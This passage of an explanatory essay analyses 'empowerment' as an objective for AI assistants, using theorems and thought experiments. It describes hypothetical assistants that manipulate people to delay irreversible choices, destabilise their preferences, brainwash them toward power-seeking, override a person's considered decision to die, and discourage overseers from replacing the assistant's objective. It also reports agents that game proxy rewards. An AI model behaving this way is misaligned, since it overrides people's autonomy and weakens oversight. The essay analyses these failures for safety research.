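Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a person in a hub wants to enter one of four rooms, and there is also a board of seven two-way toggles. A robot decides whether the doors or the toggles respond to the person. If the doors respond, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one, which gives 13 possible paths, or 3.70 bits. If the toggles respond, the person can flip any one of the seven or do nothing at each of the three steps, which gives $8^3=512$ paths, or 9 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher when the toggles respond, although the person then cannot enter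 any room.

Over ten steps, the doors score 5.36 bits and the board scores 30. The board scores higher whenever there are more toggles than goals, and the gap grows without limit as toggles or steps are added. This matters because people's goals are few and coarse compared with the number of ways the world can be. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that we care whether a room is clean, but not where each dust particle is.

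The board also scores higher than the doors under the older definition, which counts only the final state. Three steps can produce 64 settings of the board (6 bits), while the doors lead to five positions (2.32 bits).

Counting only the final state has further problems, which Turner and colleagues illustrate with small diagrams. A similar problem arises in a restaurant where a diner has soup or salad, then cake or fruit. The set menu pairs soup with cake and salad with fruit, while without it the diner can combine them freely. Two dishes are possible at each course in both cases, so empowerment is 1 bit whether it is measured one course ahead or two, even though free choice allows four different meals and the set menu only two.

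Turner and colleagues also show that empowerment can depend on whether the horizon is odd or even. For example, a person starts in a hall with three rooms that lead only back to the hall, and must move at every step. They have 1.58 bits of empowerment over one step, none over two and 1.58 again over three. The value keeps alternating as the horizon grows, so we can't avoid choosing a horizon by letting it go to infinity.

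Counting the whole path solves the menu problem, since free choice now gives 2 bits and the set menu gives 1. But it makes the relevance problem worse, because it counts more differences that nobody cares about. The toggle board scores 3.7 bits more than the doors if only the final state counts, and 5.3 bits more if the whole path counts.

### Size

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered empowerment for nearly the opposite purpose. One of their ideas for preventing side effects was to penalise an AI agent for getting into positions from which it could easily cause them. For example, a cleaning robot might be penalised for bringing a bucket of water into a room of delicate electronics, even if it didn't plan to use the water there. Since empowerment measures potential influence, the designer could subtract the robot's own empowerment from its reward.

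Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings more than how much it affects them. Suppose an agent can either press or not press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. There are two possible actions, so $I(A;S)\le H(A)\le 1$ bit. An on/off switch for a bedside lamp also gives 1 bit, and a lamp with four brightness levels gives 2. A longer horizon doesn't raise the 1-bit limit for that one choice, however far its consequences spread.

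In the second example, someone in the room writes down everything the agent does. The notes are part of the state of the world, and anyone who reads them can recover the actions exactly. So $H(A|S)=0$, and the mutual information reaches its maximum, $H(A)$. The agent therefore has maximum empowerment, even if nobody ever uses the notes.

A measure of human control can also score trivial influence above important influence. Suppose a prisoner can tap any of four signals on a pipe once a second. If the taps leave no trace, they add nothing to the prisoner's empowerment. If a guard writes them down, a minute of tapping gives the prisoner 120 bits. A key that would let the prisoner walk out to any of a thousand places gives about 10. Software that logged every keystroke would likewise give a computer user the maximum empowerment that a keyboard allows, even if the computer did nothing else they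 asked.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* discusses a related problem with definitions in which the channel ends in the agent's own sensors. In a world made of text, a command that echoes what the agent types would give it nearly maximal empowerment, and in a three-dimensional world a mirror would give it a lot. Cannell proposes measuring the agent's effect on the state of the world instead. This reduces the importance of mirrors, since a reflection is a small part of the world, but it doesn't help with the scribe, because the notes are also part of the world.

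Amodei and colleagues add that penalising empowerment could have perverse results. A robot that could break a vase might destroy it now to remove the option of breaking it later. They still thought it encouraging that such a simple quantity captures a very general notion of influence, and suggested looking for variants that penalise influence more precisely. One could give more weight to larger changes, but somebody would have to say which changes are large. The amount of matter moved would be a poor measure, since cutting the power to a million houses moves very little.

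### Skill

Empowerment is a channel capacity, which is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including ways the agent has no means of discovering. For example, a safe has a four-digit lock, and one of its 10,000 codes opens it. If the outcome is whether the door is open or shut, anyone standing at the lock has 1 bit of empowerment, because one code opens the door and the others don't. A burglar who doesn't know the code therefore has the same empowerment as the owner, who does.

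Effective empowerment, which uses the agent's actual behaviour, does distinguish an owner who knows the code to a safe from a burglar who doesn't. A burglar who tries one code at random sends 0.0015 bits to the door, while an owner who opens it half the time sends 1 bit. Subjective empowerment, which is capacity computed from the agent's beliefs instead of the true probabilities, also distinguishes them. As far as the burglar knows, every code is equally likely to open the safe, so the choice of code doesn't change the expected outcome and the burglar's subjective empowerment is zero. If someone tells the burglar the code, it rises to 1 bit.

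Cannell's example is harder to deal with. You could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency right now by typing certain fairly short sequences of characters into the internet. Judged by capacity, he writes, that wealth "is essentially already yours", as accessible as the money in your bank account. You can't take it because you can't feasibly compute the sequences. A cryptocurrency's public records generally contain enough information for someone with unlimited time to calculate the secret keys. So an ideal reasoner with access to those records would know the keys, and a model of your beliefs that treated you as an ideal reasoner would imply that the money is within your reach.

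He suggests counting only the states that an agent can probably reach, and modelling its future actions as the output of a computation with limited resources. He adds that practical methods can't compute the true capacity over long horizons, and that their approximations may reduce the problem. He also doesn't think the problem matters much for safety in particular, since any powerful AI will have to solve it to understand its own abilities.

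An assistant, however, needs to know what the person can do. Cannell expects an AI to start by modelling other minds on itself and to correct those models as evidence comes in. The initial models would be most misleading where the AI is more capable than the person. The AI might count a plan as one of the person's options because it could work the plan out quickly itself, even if the person never could.

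A related objection came up in an online discussion started by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. He had suggested that some definition of empowerment might make an AI corrigible (willing to let people correct it or shut it down), and proposed measuring people's power by how well they would achieve various goals if they had those goals. A commenter imagined an AI handing someone the "control panel of the universe". The person has all the information needed to operate it but not the intelligence, so although they can technically do anything, most of the buttons they are likely to press just make more paperclips.

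Ngo was not too worried. He replied that any model of a rational agent has to allow for the agent's limited intelligence, because otherwise none of its actions make sense. This is a reasonable defence of his proposal, which measures what people would achieve and so needs a model of how they choose. If they would mostly make paperclips, the control panel gives them little power by this measure. His reply doesn't defend channel capacity, which involves no such model and gives the control panel the highest possible score. A measure like Ngo's will also overestimate people's power if its model overestimates what they can work out.

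### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate empowerment to goal attainment by adding the person's goal to the mathematics. Suppose a person has one of $N$ possible goals, and an observer who doesn't know which considers them equally likely. Call the goal $G$ and the path of states that follows $\xi$. Goal revelation is the mutual information between them:

$$\text{Rev}(s)=I(G;\xi\mid s)=H(G\mid s)-H(G\mid \xi,s).$$

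The mutual information between a person's goal and what happens measures how much an observer learns about the goal, on average, by watching. It can't exceed $\log_2 N$, the observer's initial uncertainty about which of $N$ goals the person has. In the hub with four rooms, a person who can open the doors goes straight to the room they want, so the observer learns 2 bits. If only the toggles respond, the person keeps trying a door that doesn't open. All four goals then produce the same path, and the observer learns nothing.

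The main theorem places revelation in a chain of inequalities:

$$B(s)\;\le\;\text{Rev}(s)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}(s).$$

On the far right is empowerment, in the version that lets the person react to events and counts the whole path. Next to it is directed information, which here measures the influence that passes from the person's actual behaviour into the world. On the far left is a bound that depends on goal attainment. Let $p$ be the probability that the person reaches a goal if they pursue it, averaged over the $N$ goals. In the simplest case,

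$$B=\log_2 N-h(p)-(1-p)\log_2(N-1)$$

if $p$ is at least $1/N$, and zero otherwise. Here $h(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. For four goals that the person reaches 90% of the time, $B$ is 1.37 bits. The general version can discount late successes and give less weight to unreliable ones, both of which only lower the bound.

The proof of the first inequality has the observer guess that the person's goal is the one they reached. If no path satisfies two goals, this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result, then limits how uncertain the observer can remain about the goal, so people who usually achieve their goals also reveal them.

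The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The gap between revelation and directed information is influence that the goal doesn't explain, for example when someone tries things at random. This gap is zero if the goal and history fully determine the person's actions. The third inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over a set of behaviours that includes the person's actual behaviour. The gap here is influence that the person could exert but doesn't. On the toggle board, this gap is the whole 9 bits.

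If the person reaches every goal with certainty, $B$ equals $\log_2 N$, which forces revelation to its maximum and sets a lower bound on the other two quantities. The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction. Empowerment can be high while revelation is zero, as on the toggle board, and revelation can be high even if the person never gets what they want.

Revelation can be low either because different goals lead to the same behaviour or because different behaviours have outcomes that look the same. If a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal, however well the person carries out those behaviours.

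### A reversed heating switch

Suppose a heating switch is wired backwards, so that "on" turns the heating off and "off" turns it on. The occupant, who doesn't know this, is equally likely to want the room warm or cool. They set the switch to "on" when they want it warm and "off" when they want it cool, so they always get the opposite of what they want.

Each setting of the switch has one certain result and the two settings are equally common, so $H(S)=1$, $H(S|A)=0$ and the switch carries 1 bit. Its capacity is also 1 bit, and so is revelation, even though the occupant never gets what they want. Anyone who knows about the wiring can infer from a cold room that the occupant wanted it warm.

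| Heating | Goal attained | $B$ | Revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch works | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Switch works 90% of the time | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Switch has no effect, heating comes on at random | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch reversed, occupant unaware | 0% | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Switch reversed, occupant aware | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

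An occupant who doesn't know the switch is reversed would be better off with heating that came on at random, which would suit them half the time. But random heating scores lowest on both empowerment and revelation, and the reversed switch scores higher than one that works correctly nine times in ten. An assistant that chose between those two switches by maximising either measure would pick the one that always does the opposite of what the occupant wants.

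Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the general result for interfaces through which a person pursuing one goal never brings about a different one. If such an interface is scrambled, so that pursuing one goal has the results that used to follow from pursuing another, revelation stays the same, but the probability of attaining any goal whose results have changed falls to zero. In their example, a person with two possible goals attains theirs 90% of the time and otherwise ends up with the same failure whichever goal they had. Revelation is 0.9 bits before and after scrambling, although the person never succeeds afterwards. So no quantity that stays the same under such scrambling can guarantee any level of goal attainment.

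In practice, the occupant would probably work out what was wrong after a cold night or two. The proof holds the person's behaviour fixed when it compares interfaces, but a person who learns the new arrangement recovers everything they lost. Learning is easy with two settings, which can be arranged in only two ways, but harder with eight buttons, which can be arranged in 40,320. So relabelling does most harm where there are many options, where mistakes are serious, or where the arrangement keeps changing before anyone can learn it.

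### Overlapping goals and random worlds

The bound $B$ requires that no path satisfies two goals, which is rarely true of people's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second bound for goals that overlap. Let $\bar P$ be the fraction of attempts in which the person attains the goal they are pursuing, and let $\bar K$ be the average number of the $N$ goals that an attempt satisfies, whether the person intended them or not. Then $\bar K/N$ is the success rate one would expect by chance, and

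$$\text{Rev}\;\ge\;\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

Suppose there are ten goals and an attempt satisfies two of them on average, so the chance rate is 20%. If people attain the goal they are pursuing 80% of the time, revelation is at least 1.2 bits, and if they attain it 20% of the time, the bound is zero. But if they never attain it, the bound rises to 0.32 bits, because a system that reliably avoids giving people what they want also reveals what they want. Anyone using the bound therefore has to check that success is above the chance rate.

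Both quantities can be estimated from records of how people use a system, if the records show which goal each person was pursuing and which goals each attempt satisfied. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the bound to monitor how much power users retain. They advise against training a system on it, because rewarding a system for its score on a measure makes the measure unreliable.

They also checked how often the measures disagree in environments that weren't designed to make them disagree. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each. In each situation a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average revelation 0.497 and average $B$ 0.274. The situation with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the situation with the highest $B$ had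 the most revelation in 41.8%. By chance, each pair would agree 2% of the time.

The disagreements were mostly small. The situation with the highest $B$ was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation, and the one with the most revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. So in these worlds each measure is a fairly good guide to the next. But the design excludes the toggle board and the reversed switch, since every outcome is somebody's goal and the person knows what each action does. Random environments can't show how often real situations resemble those two cases.

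The theorems also assume that everyone can observe the full state of the world, and that the person has a single goal that doesn't change during the period. The values depend on which goals are on the list, and a robot that calculates goal attainment needs a model of how the person would pursue each one. If that model is wrong, the bound applies to the imagined person rather than the real one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, revelation or their measure of goal attainment would by itself be a safe objective for an AI system.

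## Thought experiments about a capable system that maximises human empowerment

The toggle board and the reversed switch score highly on empowerment but leave a person without useful control. Such cases may never come up if people only use empowerment to compare ordinary situations, but an AI system that maximises somebody's empowerment searches for the highest score, and a capable one could find situations its designers never considered. Most of the evidence about what would happen then comes from thought experiments and two theorems about simpler models.

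Researchers still propose systems of roughly this kind. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. This objective is narrower than general empowerment because it concerns only control over the AI itself, but it also puts one kind of human power above every other objective.

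### Why a stronger search can make things worse

In everyday situations, actions that raise a person's empowerment usually raise their control too. Repairing a wheelchair or unlocking a door does both, so an assistant limited to such actions will do well by maximising empowerment. A more capable assistant can compare more plans, including stranger ones, and a few of these may score very highly on empowerment for reasons unrelated to control. Because the assistant chooses the plan with the highest score, it will choose one of these if it finds one.

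Suppose ordinary plans score up to 10 bits and their scores reflect real control, but one plan in 100,000 scores 30 bits and gives the person no control. An assistant that compares 100 random plans has about a one in 1,000 chance of finding a bad one. An assistant that compares a million will almost certainly find one and choose it. Comparing more plans gives better results until the assistant finds a bad one, so a weak assistant's good record is poor evidence about how a strong one will behave.

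The argument depends on bad plans scoring higher than good ones. Channel capacity can be wrong by many bits; over ten steps, the useless toggle board scores about 25 bits more than the doors. If the measure's errors were always smaller than a bit, more search would give less control than the score suggested but would rarely do harm.

Cannell thinks empowerment is unusually safe from over-optimisation because the best long-term plans for almost all goals converge on it. But those plans diverge when it is time to use the resources, as in the example of the woman and her savings.

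### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2021) prove a version of the over-optimisation argument. They describe the world by a list of numbers, called attributes, and a person's utility $U$ increases with each of them. The attributes share limited resources, so only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. A robot receives a proxy that increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot then changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

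One example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which gives a utility of 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement raises utility at first, and it can reach its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are 5. But the proxy can keep rising until revenue and engagement are 7.07 each and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1, which is less than at the start.

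Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

The second theorem gives conditions under which this must end badly. For every level of utility $u$, however low, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. If this holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising any continuous proxy of this kind will eventually bring utility down to $u$ or lower. The converse also holds. If the compactness condition fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss. The condition is met, for example,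 if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, the utility it adds relative to the resources it uses shrinks towards zero as it grows, and increasing it always takes more than a negligible amount of resources.

Empowerment meets some of these conditions. It leaves out things people care about, such as whether they enjoy what they have. Time and money are limited, and extra options probably have diminishing returns. A person can also have many options and still be miserable, so an omitted attribute can fall very low.

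But the theorem requires a proxy that always rises when one of its attributes does, and empowerment can stop rising because the number of available actions limits it. An assistant that reached this limit by logging every keystroke could not increase empowerment further by taking resources away from the rest of the person's life, unless it could also give them more keys. The theorem also assumes that people want more of every attribute, which is doubtful for control. One commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gave the example of somebody who would prefer not to be able to destroy the sun with a typo.

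The theorem shows how an objective can cause great harm just by leaving something out, even if everything it includes is good. It doesn't prove that maximising empowerment must end badly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two ways to avoid the loss. In the first, the robot keeps every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, so that an improvement in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. In the second, the person regularly replaces the proxy with one that covers what they currently care about most. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't obstruct the replacement. As with the off switch, an empowerment maximiser would have a reason to preserve the person's ability to replace its objective, but also a reason to discourage them from using it.

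### Eight buildings and one choice

A woman owns a plot of land and may put up any one of eight buildings. She can't undo her choice. While the plot is empty, she has $\log_2 8=3$ bits of empowerment over it, and once she builds she has none. (Leaving the plot empty is a ninth possibility, which would make it 3.17 bits, but ignoring it keeps the numbers simple.) Her assistant adds up her empowerment over ten steps and gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before. If she builds in the first step, the score is 3. If she keeps the plot empty throughout, it is

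$$3\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^9)=19.5.$$

To get the same score from an immediate choice, the assistant would have to offer her about 760,000 different buildings.

Physically stopping her from building would not help the assistant. If she can't build, nothing she does affects the plot, so her empowerment is zero. Locking her out for all ten steps would score 0, which is worse than letting her build at once. Persuading her to wait would help, because capacity depends on what she *could* do, and she still has 3 bits at every step. The same is true if the assistant distracts her, makes her afraid of choosing wrongly or keeps finding more brochures for her to read.

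The assistant could also delay the effect of each decision by three steps and let her change it in the meantime. If the horizon is long enough to include the result, she keeps her 3 bits for three steps even if she decides at once, and the score rises from 3 to 8.1. A cooling-off period may help people who tend to regret their decisions, but it would raise the assistant's score even if she had been sure for years.

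Effective empowerment removes the assistant's incentive to make her wait, because it measures the information in what she actually does. The score is zero if she predictably leaves the plot empty, and 3 bits if she builds in the first step and the assistant assigns equal probability to all eight buildings.

But the assistant now gains if she becomes less predictable. If she knows what she wants and the assistant knows her well enough to predict it, the score is zero. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that she will build a greenhouse and considers the other seven buildings equally likely. Her choice then carries 0.75 bits. If the assistant unsettled her until she was equally likely to choose any of the eight, her choice would carry 3 bits. Making her hesitate at random would raise the score further. If she has about a one in three chance of building at each step and picks the building at random,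 the expected score is 4.8 bits with the same discounting, because the timing also carries information.

### Treating a means as an end

The empty plot is useful to the woman because she can build on it, but the assistant treats it as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can ruin the result.

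In their example, an agent moves between three states. Its reward is 0 in an ordinary state, −1 at a stepping stone, and a large value $M$ at the goal, from which it returns to the ordinary state. Each attempt to move from the ordinary state to the stepping stone succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the stepping stone, the agent can go on to the goal or stay indefinitely.

Let $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. An agent that always moves on earns

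$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}=0.97$$

per step on average. Now suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and pays the agent 5 for each step it spends at the stepping stone. By the designer's score, staying there pays 5 per step, while moving on pays only 1.03, because after each visit to the goal the agent needs about a hundred steps to get back to the stepping stone. The agent therefore stays there for good. By the true reward it loses 1 per step, the worst result possible. Any payment above 0.99, about 1% of what the goal is worth, is enough to cause this.

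The theorem covers proxies that mix the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the future reward that the state makes possible. If the share given to value never falls below some fixed minimum, however small, the best policy for the proxy is always to stay at the stepping stone for large enough $M$ and small enough $\epsilon$. According to Marklund and colleagues, this happens because the agent can't visit the most rewarding state often and can spend as long as it likes in a useful but unrewarding state.

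Both are true of the plot of land, since the woman can build only once but can leave it empty for as long as she likes. The theorem doesn't cover empowerment directly, because it applies only to the three-state example and the value in it depends on the true reward, whereas empowerment ignores what the woman wants. But it does show that delay can be the best plan even under a proxy that is mostly correct.

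Marklund and colleagues describe the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned from people's judgements, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A hypothetical AI therapist could fail in the same way. If it is rewarded each time a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a minute, it may never move on to the longer periods needed for a cure, because a cured patient would stop coming.

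They also mention a method by Andrew Ng and colleagues for rewarding progress without changing which plan is best. It rewards changes in how well placed an agent is. If $\Phi(s)$ is a person's empowerment in state $s$, the assistant receives $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ at each step. When we add up these rewards with discounting, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

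As $T$ grows, the first term on the right goes to zero, as long as empowerment stays bounded. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the assistant does, so it no longer has a reason to make the woman wait, but it also has no reason to do anything else. Used this way, empowerment could help an assistant learn faster how to pursue a goal, but somebody would have to supply the goal.

### Resources that nobody spends

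Commenters on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* pointed out that people often give up options on purpose. Tourists pay for deep-ocean submarine trips, during which they can do little, and environmentalists volunteer to be tied to trees. Cannell replied that much of this only converts one kind of empowerment into another. The submarine trip costs money but provides knowledge and a good story, which bring social influence. He accepted that some purchases do reduce empowerment, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

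Conversion explains some spending, but it wrongly makes the assistant's approval of the trip depend on influence. If the story brings the tourist less influence than the money would have, the assistant would advise against the trip, however much the tourist wants to see the ocean.

Cannell also suggested tuning the assistant's discount rate to match the person's, so that it would give up some long-term options for short-term ones. Suppose someone can have either 3 bits of empowerment at each of ten steps, or 5 bits at each of the first two steps and 1 bit at each of the remaining eight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steady plan has the higher discounted total, 19.5 bits to 14.1. With a factor of 0.5, the other plan has the higher total, 8.0 bits to 6.0. A lower discount factor can therefore make an assistant more willing to let people have their options early.

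Discounting future empowerment doesn't make the assistant willing to let people use up their options. With a discount factor of 0.5, building at once scores 3 and waiting scores 6.0. Even with a factor of 0.1, waiting scores 3.3. Waiting scores higher at any factor above zero, because building never adds any empowerment.

His other suggestion, combining empowerment with learned human values, can work. Suppose the assistant also counts the woman's enjoyment of the finished building, at $w$ points for each step after she builds. For each of those steps, it compares $w$ points with the 3 bits she would have had with an empty plot. If $w$ is greater than 3, she should build at once, and if it is less, she should never build, whatever the discount factor. The result therefore depends on how many bits her enjoyment is worth, and setting that number requires somebody to know what she wants.

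### Changing what people want

Steven Byrnes asked how the formula would distinguish between two actions that both increase a person's empowerment. In the first, the AI spends Monday gathering resources, then gives them to the person on Tuesday to use for the rest of their life. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday they acquire more resources themselves.

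Cannell answered that an AI more capable than humans would do better to generate the wealth itself than to brainwash somebody into generating it. This seems right about producing wealth. But the assistant in the example of the eight buildings gains if the woman doesn't spend, and it doesn't need her to produce anything.

More wealth doesn't necessarily remove that incentive. Suppose the assistant can give her a new plot at every step. If she builds on each one as it arrives, she has 3 bits at every step and the score is 19.5. If she never builds, the plots accumulate and she has 3 bits, then 6, then 9 and so on, provided she could build on all of them at once. The score is then 90.8. The assistant gains 71 bits by persuading her to wait, compared with 16.5 when there was only one plot. The incentive would disappear only if she had so much that spending some of it made no difference to what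 she could do.

In the essay itself, Cannell accepts that an AI would probably influence people. He describes using clever words to steer them towards greater empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit". If human minds eventually became the limit on human empowerment, the AI would try to change them too. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, and that the AI would preserve or improve fun, because much of what people enjoy is related to empowerment.

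Charlie Steiner compared changing values to water running downhill. People may want their values to develop, as a stream may run into a nearby pond. The ocean is a worse destination, because so many rivers lead to it that its water keeps no trace of where it began. An empowerment maximiser might similarly turn an ordinary person, a sadist and a machine that wanted only paperclips into the same agent, which wanted only power.

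Cannell replied that the AI has no incentive to change people's long-term goals, because the score doesn't depend on them, though it might have one to make them more patient. This is partly right, because in the building example the score is the same whether the woman prefers a greenhouse or a workshop. But the score depends on how soon she acts on her preference, so the assistant has a reason to weaken any wish that leads to an irreversible decision. For the same reason, its score doesn't fall if such a wish disappears by accident. Steiner similarly said that the AI might leave her goals alone and still stop them from affecting the world.

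### Death and other final decisions

Death removes all of a person's future empowerment. JenniferRM, another commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, imagined deciding to die after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. She asked how an AI that maximised her empowerment would react.

Cannell said that the AI would never want JenniferRM to give up, but that by then she might be so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered. He added that an AI serving humanity as a whole might accept some deaths because they would hardly lower total empowerment. JenniferRM replied that the design had failed if she had to overpower the AI or bargain with it to get something she might validly want. She also noted that the AI would object to anything that left her with less than the maximum empowerment, not just to her death.

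Cannell then argued that preventing suicide was a point in empowerment's favour, because a perfectly aligned AI would do the same. He imagined Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a tumour in his brain. Bob would have wanted protection from this beforehand, and afterwards he would probably still accept a cure. Cannell believed that most people who want to die would choose to be free of their suffering instead if they could.

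His example is a good argument for treating Bob's tumour, but it relies on what Bob wants before and after the accident, which empowerment ignores. An empowerment maximiser would respond in the same way to Bob and to an incurable, dying patient in great pain who has thought about the decision for months. Another commenter pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and thought it could be the right choice in some situations. Somebody who opposes euthanasia in every case could welcome the AI's refusal, but would still have to explain why the AI would also resist marriages, promises and organ donations.

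Some restrictions raise empowerment over a long enough horizon. A fence at the top of the stairs removes an option but prevents injuries that would remove far more. An assistant with a long horizon could also help someone who asked to be kept away from an addictive drug. But it would approve of a commitment, such as a marriage or a promise, only if the commitment led to more options later, and many people make these commitments without expecting more options.

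### Information taken from people

In the discussion of mutual-information interfaces where he described the coin, John Wentworth also imagined an AI extracting every bit of information it could from a person and putting it into the environment. This is a risk for measures based on what people actually do. Someone who chooses between eight equally likely options once an hour supplies 3 bits an hour. If the system asks the same kind of question every second, they supply 10,800 bits an hour. A system that maximised this quantity would score higher by keeping people answering questions, whether or not the questions were useful to them.

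An AI could increase channel capacity by building equipment that turns each possible action into a different outcome, even if people never used it. A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagined an AI forcing somebody to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Encryption preserves information, so the person would have enormous influence, but they would have almost no chance of getting a universe they liked.

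The box can easily score higher than a helpful assistant because every typo changes the universe. A thousand keystrokes on a keyboard with 30 keys can carry about 4,900 bits. A helpful assistant reads the text as a request, so it ignores spelling mistakes and treats different wordings of the same request alike. If it can do a million different things in response, the text carries at most 20 bits into the outcome.

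One could calculate capacity from the person's own beliefs instead. Someone who can't predict what the box will do would then have no empowerment over it, just as the burglar has none over the safe. This avoids the problem with the box, but the assistant could now raise the score by changing the person's beliefs, for example by persuading them that a dead switch works.

### Echoes, mirrors and the later self

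If the channel ends in the person's senses, an assistant could raise the score by giving them a virtual-reality headset that turned each of a thousand gestures into a different picture, much like Cannell's echo command or mirror. The headset would give about 10 bits per gesture, even if the gestures changed nothing outside it. Cannell notes that people find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially in virtual reality, so they might not object.

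Wherever the channel ends, an assistant that adds up someone's empowerment over the years must decide who counts as that person in each future it predicts. Cannell infers that an empowerment maximiser would have to preserve people's identity, and says that any disaster here would be a failure to recognise the future self rather than a failure of empowerment.

Steiner replied that the AI would treat identity as a constraint. It would choose the future with the most empowerment among those that passed an identity test. Suppose the test requires that a person keep 90% of their character from one year to the next. The AI could then change whichever tenth most limits their empowerment, such as their willingness to spend. If it did this every year, 35% of the original character might remain after ten years, even though the person had passed every test. Comparing the person with their original character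 each year would prevent this drift, but would also limit changes that the person wanted. Either way, somebody has to decide which parts of a character matter, and channel capacity doesn't help with that decision.

A related question is whose empowerment counts. Cannell writes that an AI serving a fixed list of people might try to end reproduction, which uses up resources, and that this becomes less likely as the list widens. Byrnes worried about AI systems that learn concern for others through training. Someone distressed by another person's helplessness can help, but they can also avoid thinking about the person or stop regarding them as someone who matters. Byrnes saw no clear way to ensure that an AI would learn to help rather than respond in one of the other ways.

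### Capability and literal pursuit

These thought experiments require different amounts of capability. The assistant needs very little to prefer the empty plot, because looking one step ahead is enough to show that building reduces the woman's empowerment from 3 bits to zero. To act on that preference, it must be able to affect her decision. A copilot that can override the controls can do this easily, as in a simulated lunar lander that hovered instead of landing. Talking somebody out of a project they have planned for years requires a detailed understanding of that person, and the encrypting box requires control over much of the world. A weak assistant might therefore have the same objective without causing any of these problems.

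Rough estimates of empowerment do not protect reliably. A system that uses them might miss the encrypting box, but it could also find plans whose empowerment it greatly overestimates. Cannell thinks developers are less likely to use bad approximations, and that bad approximations would handicap a selfish AI just as much as an altruistic one. This handicap may limit the harm such a system could do, but it wouldn't make the system helpful.

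The cases also assume that the system pursues the measured quantity itself. This assumption fits a planner that calculates channel capacity and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is less certain for a system trained with empowerment as a reward, which may have learned to pursue something else that earned reward during training. A language model told to empower people would probably rely on the everyday meaning of the word, and might understand that helping the woman to build is empowering and that making her hesitate is not.

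Byrnes expected an AI to have that everyday concept, but doubted that it would be reliable in unfamiliar situations. He had the concept himself but had no idea how somebody would spend $1 trillion to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He suggested that people work out a formula in advance, give it to the AI and train it on many worked examples. This would make the AI's aim clearer. But if the formula were channel capacity added up over time, an AI that had learned it correctly would still aim for the woman to leave her plot empty.

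## Experiments in simulated worlds

Researchers have trained assistants with objectives like these in small simulated worlds. The person each assistant helps is also a program, with a goal that the researchers know but the assistant usually doesn't. The researchers can therefore check whether an assistant that raises its score on the objective also helps the person reach that goal.

### Opening doors and blocking hallways

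In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper to give another agent, the leader, more choice. They measured choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in $n$ steps. Entropic choice is the entropy $H(S)$ of the leader's state after $n$ steps, given how the leader behaves. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

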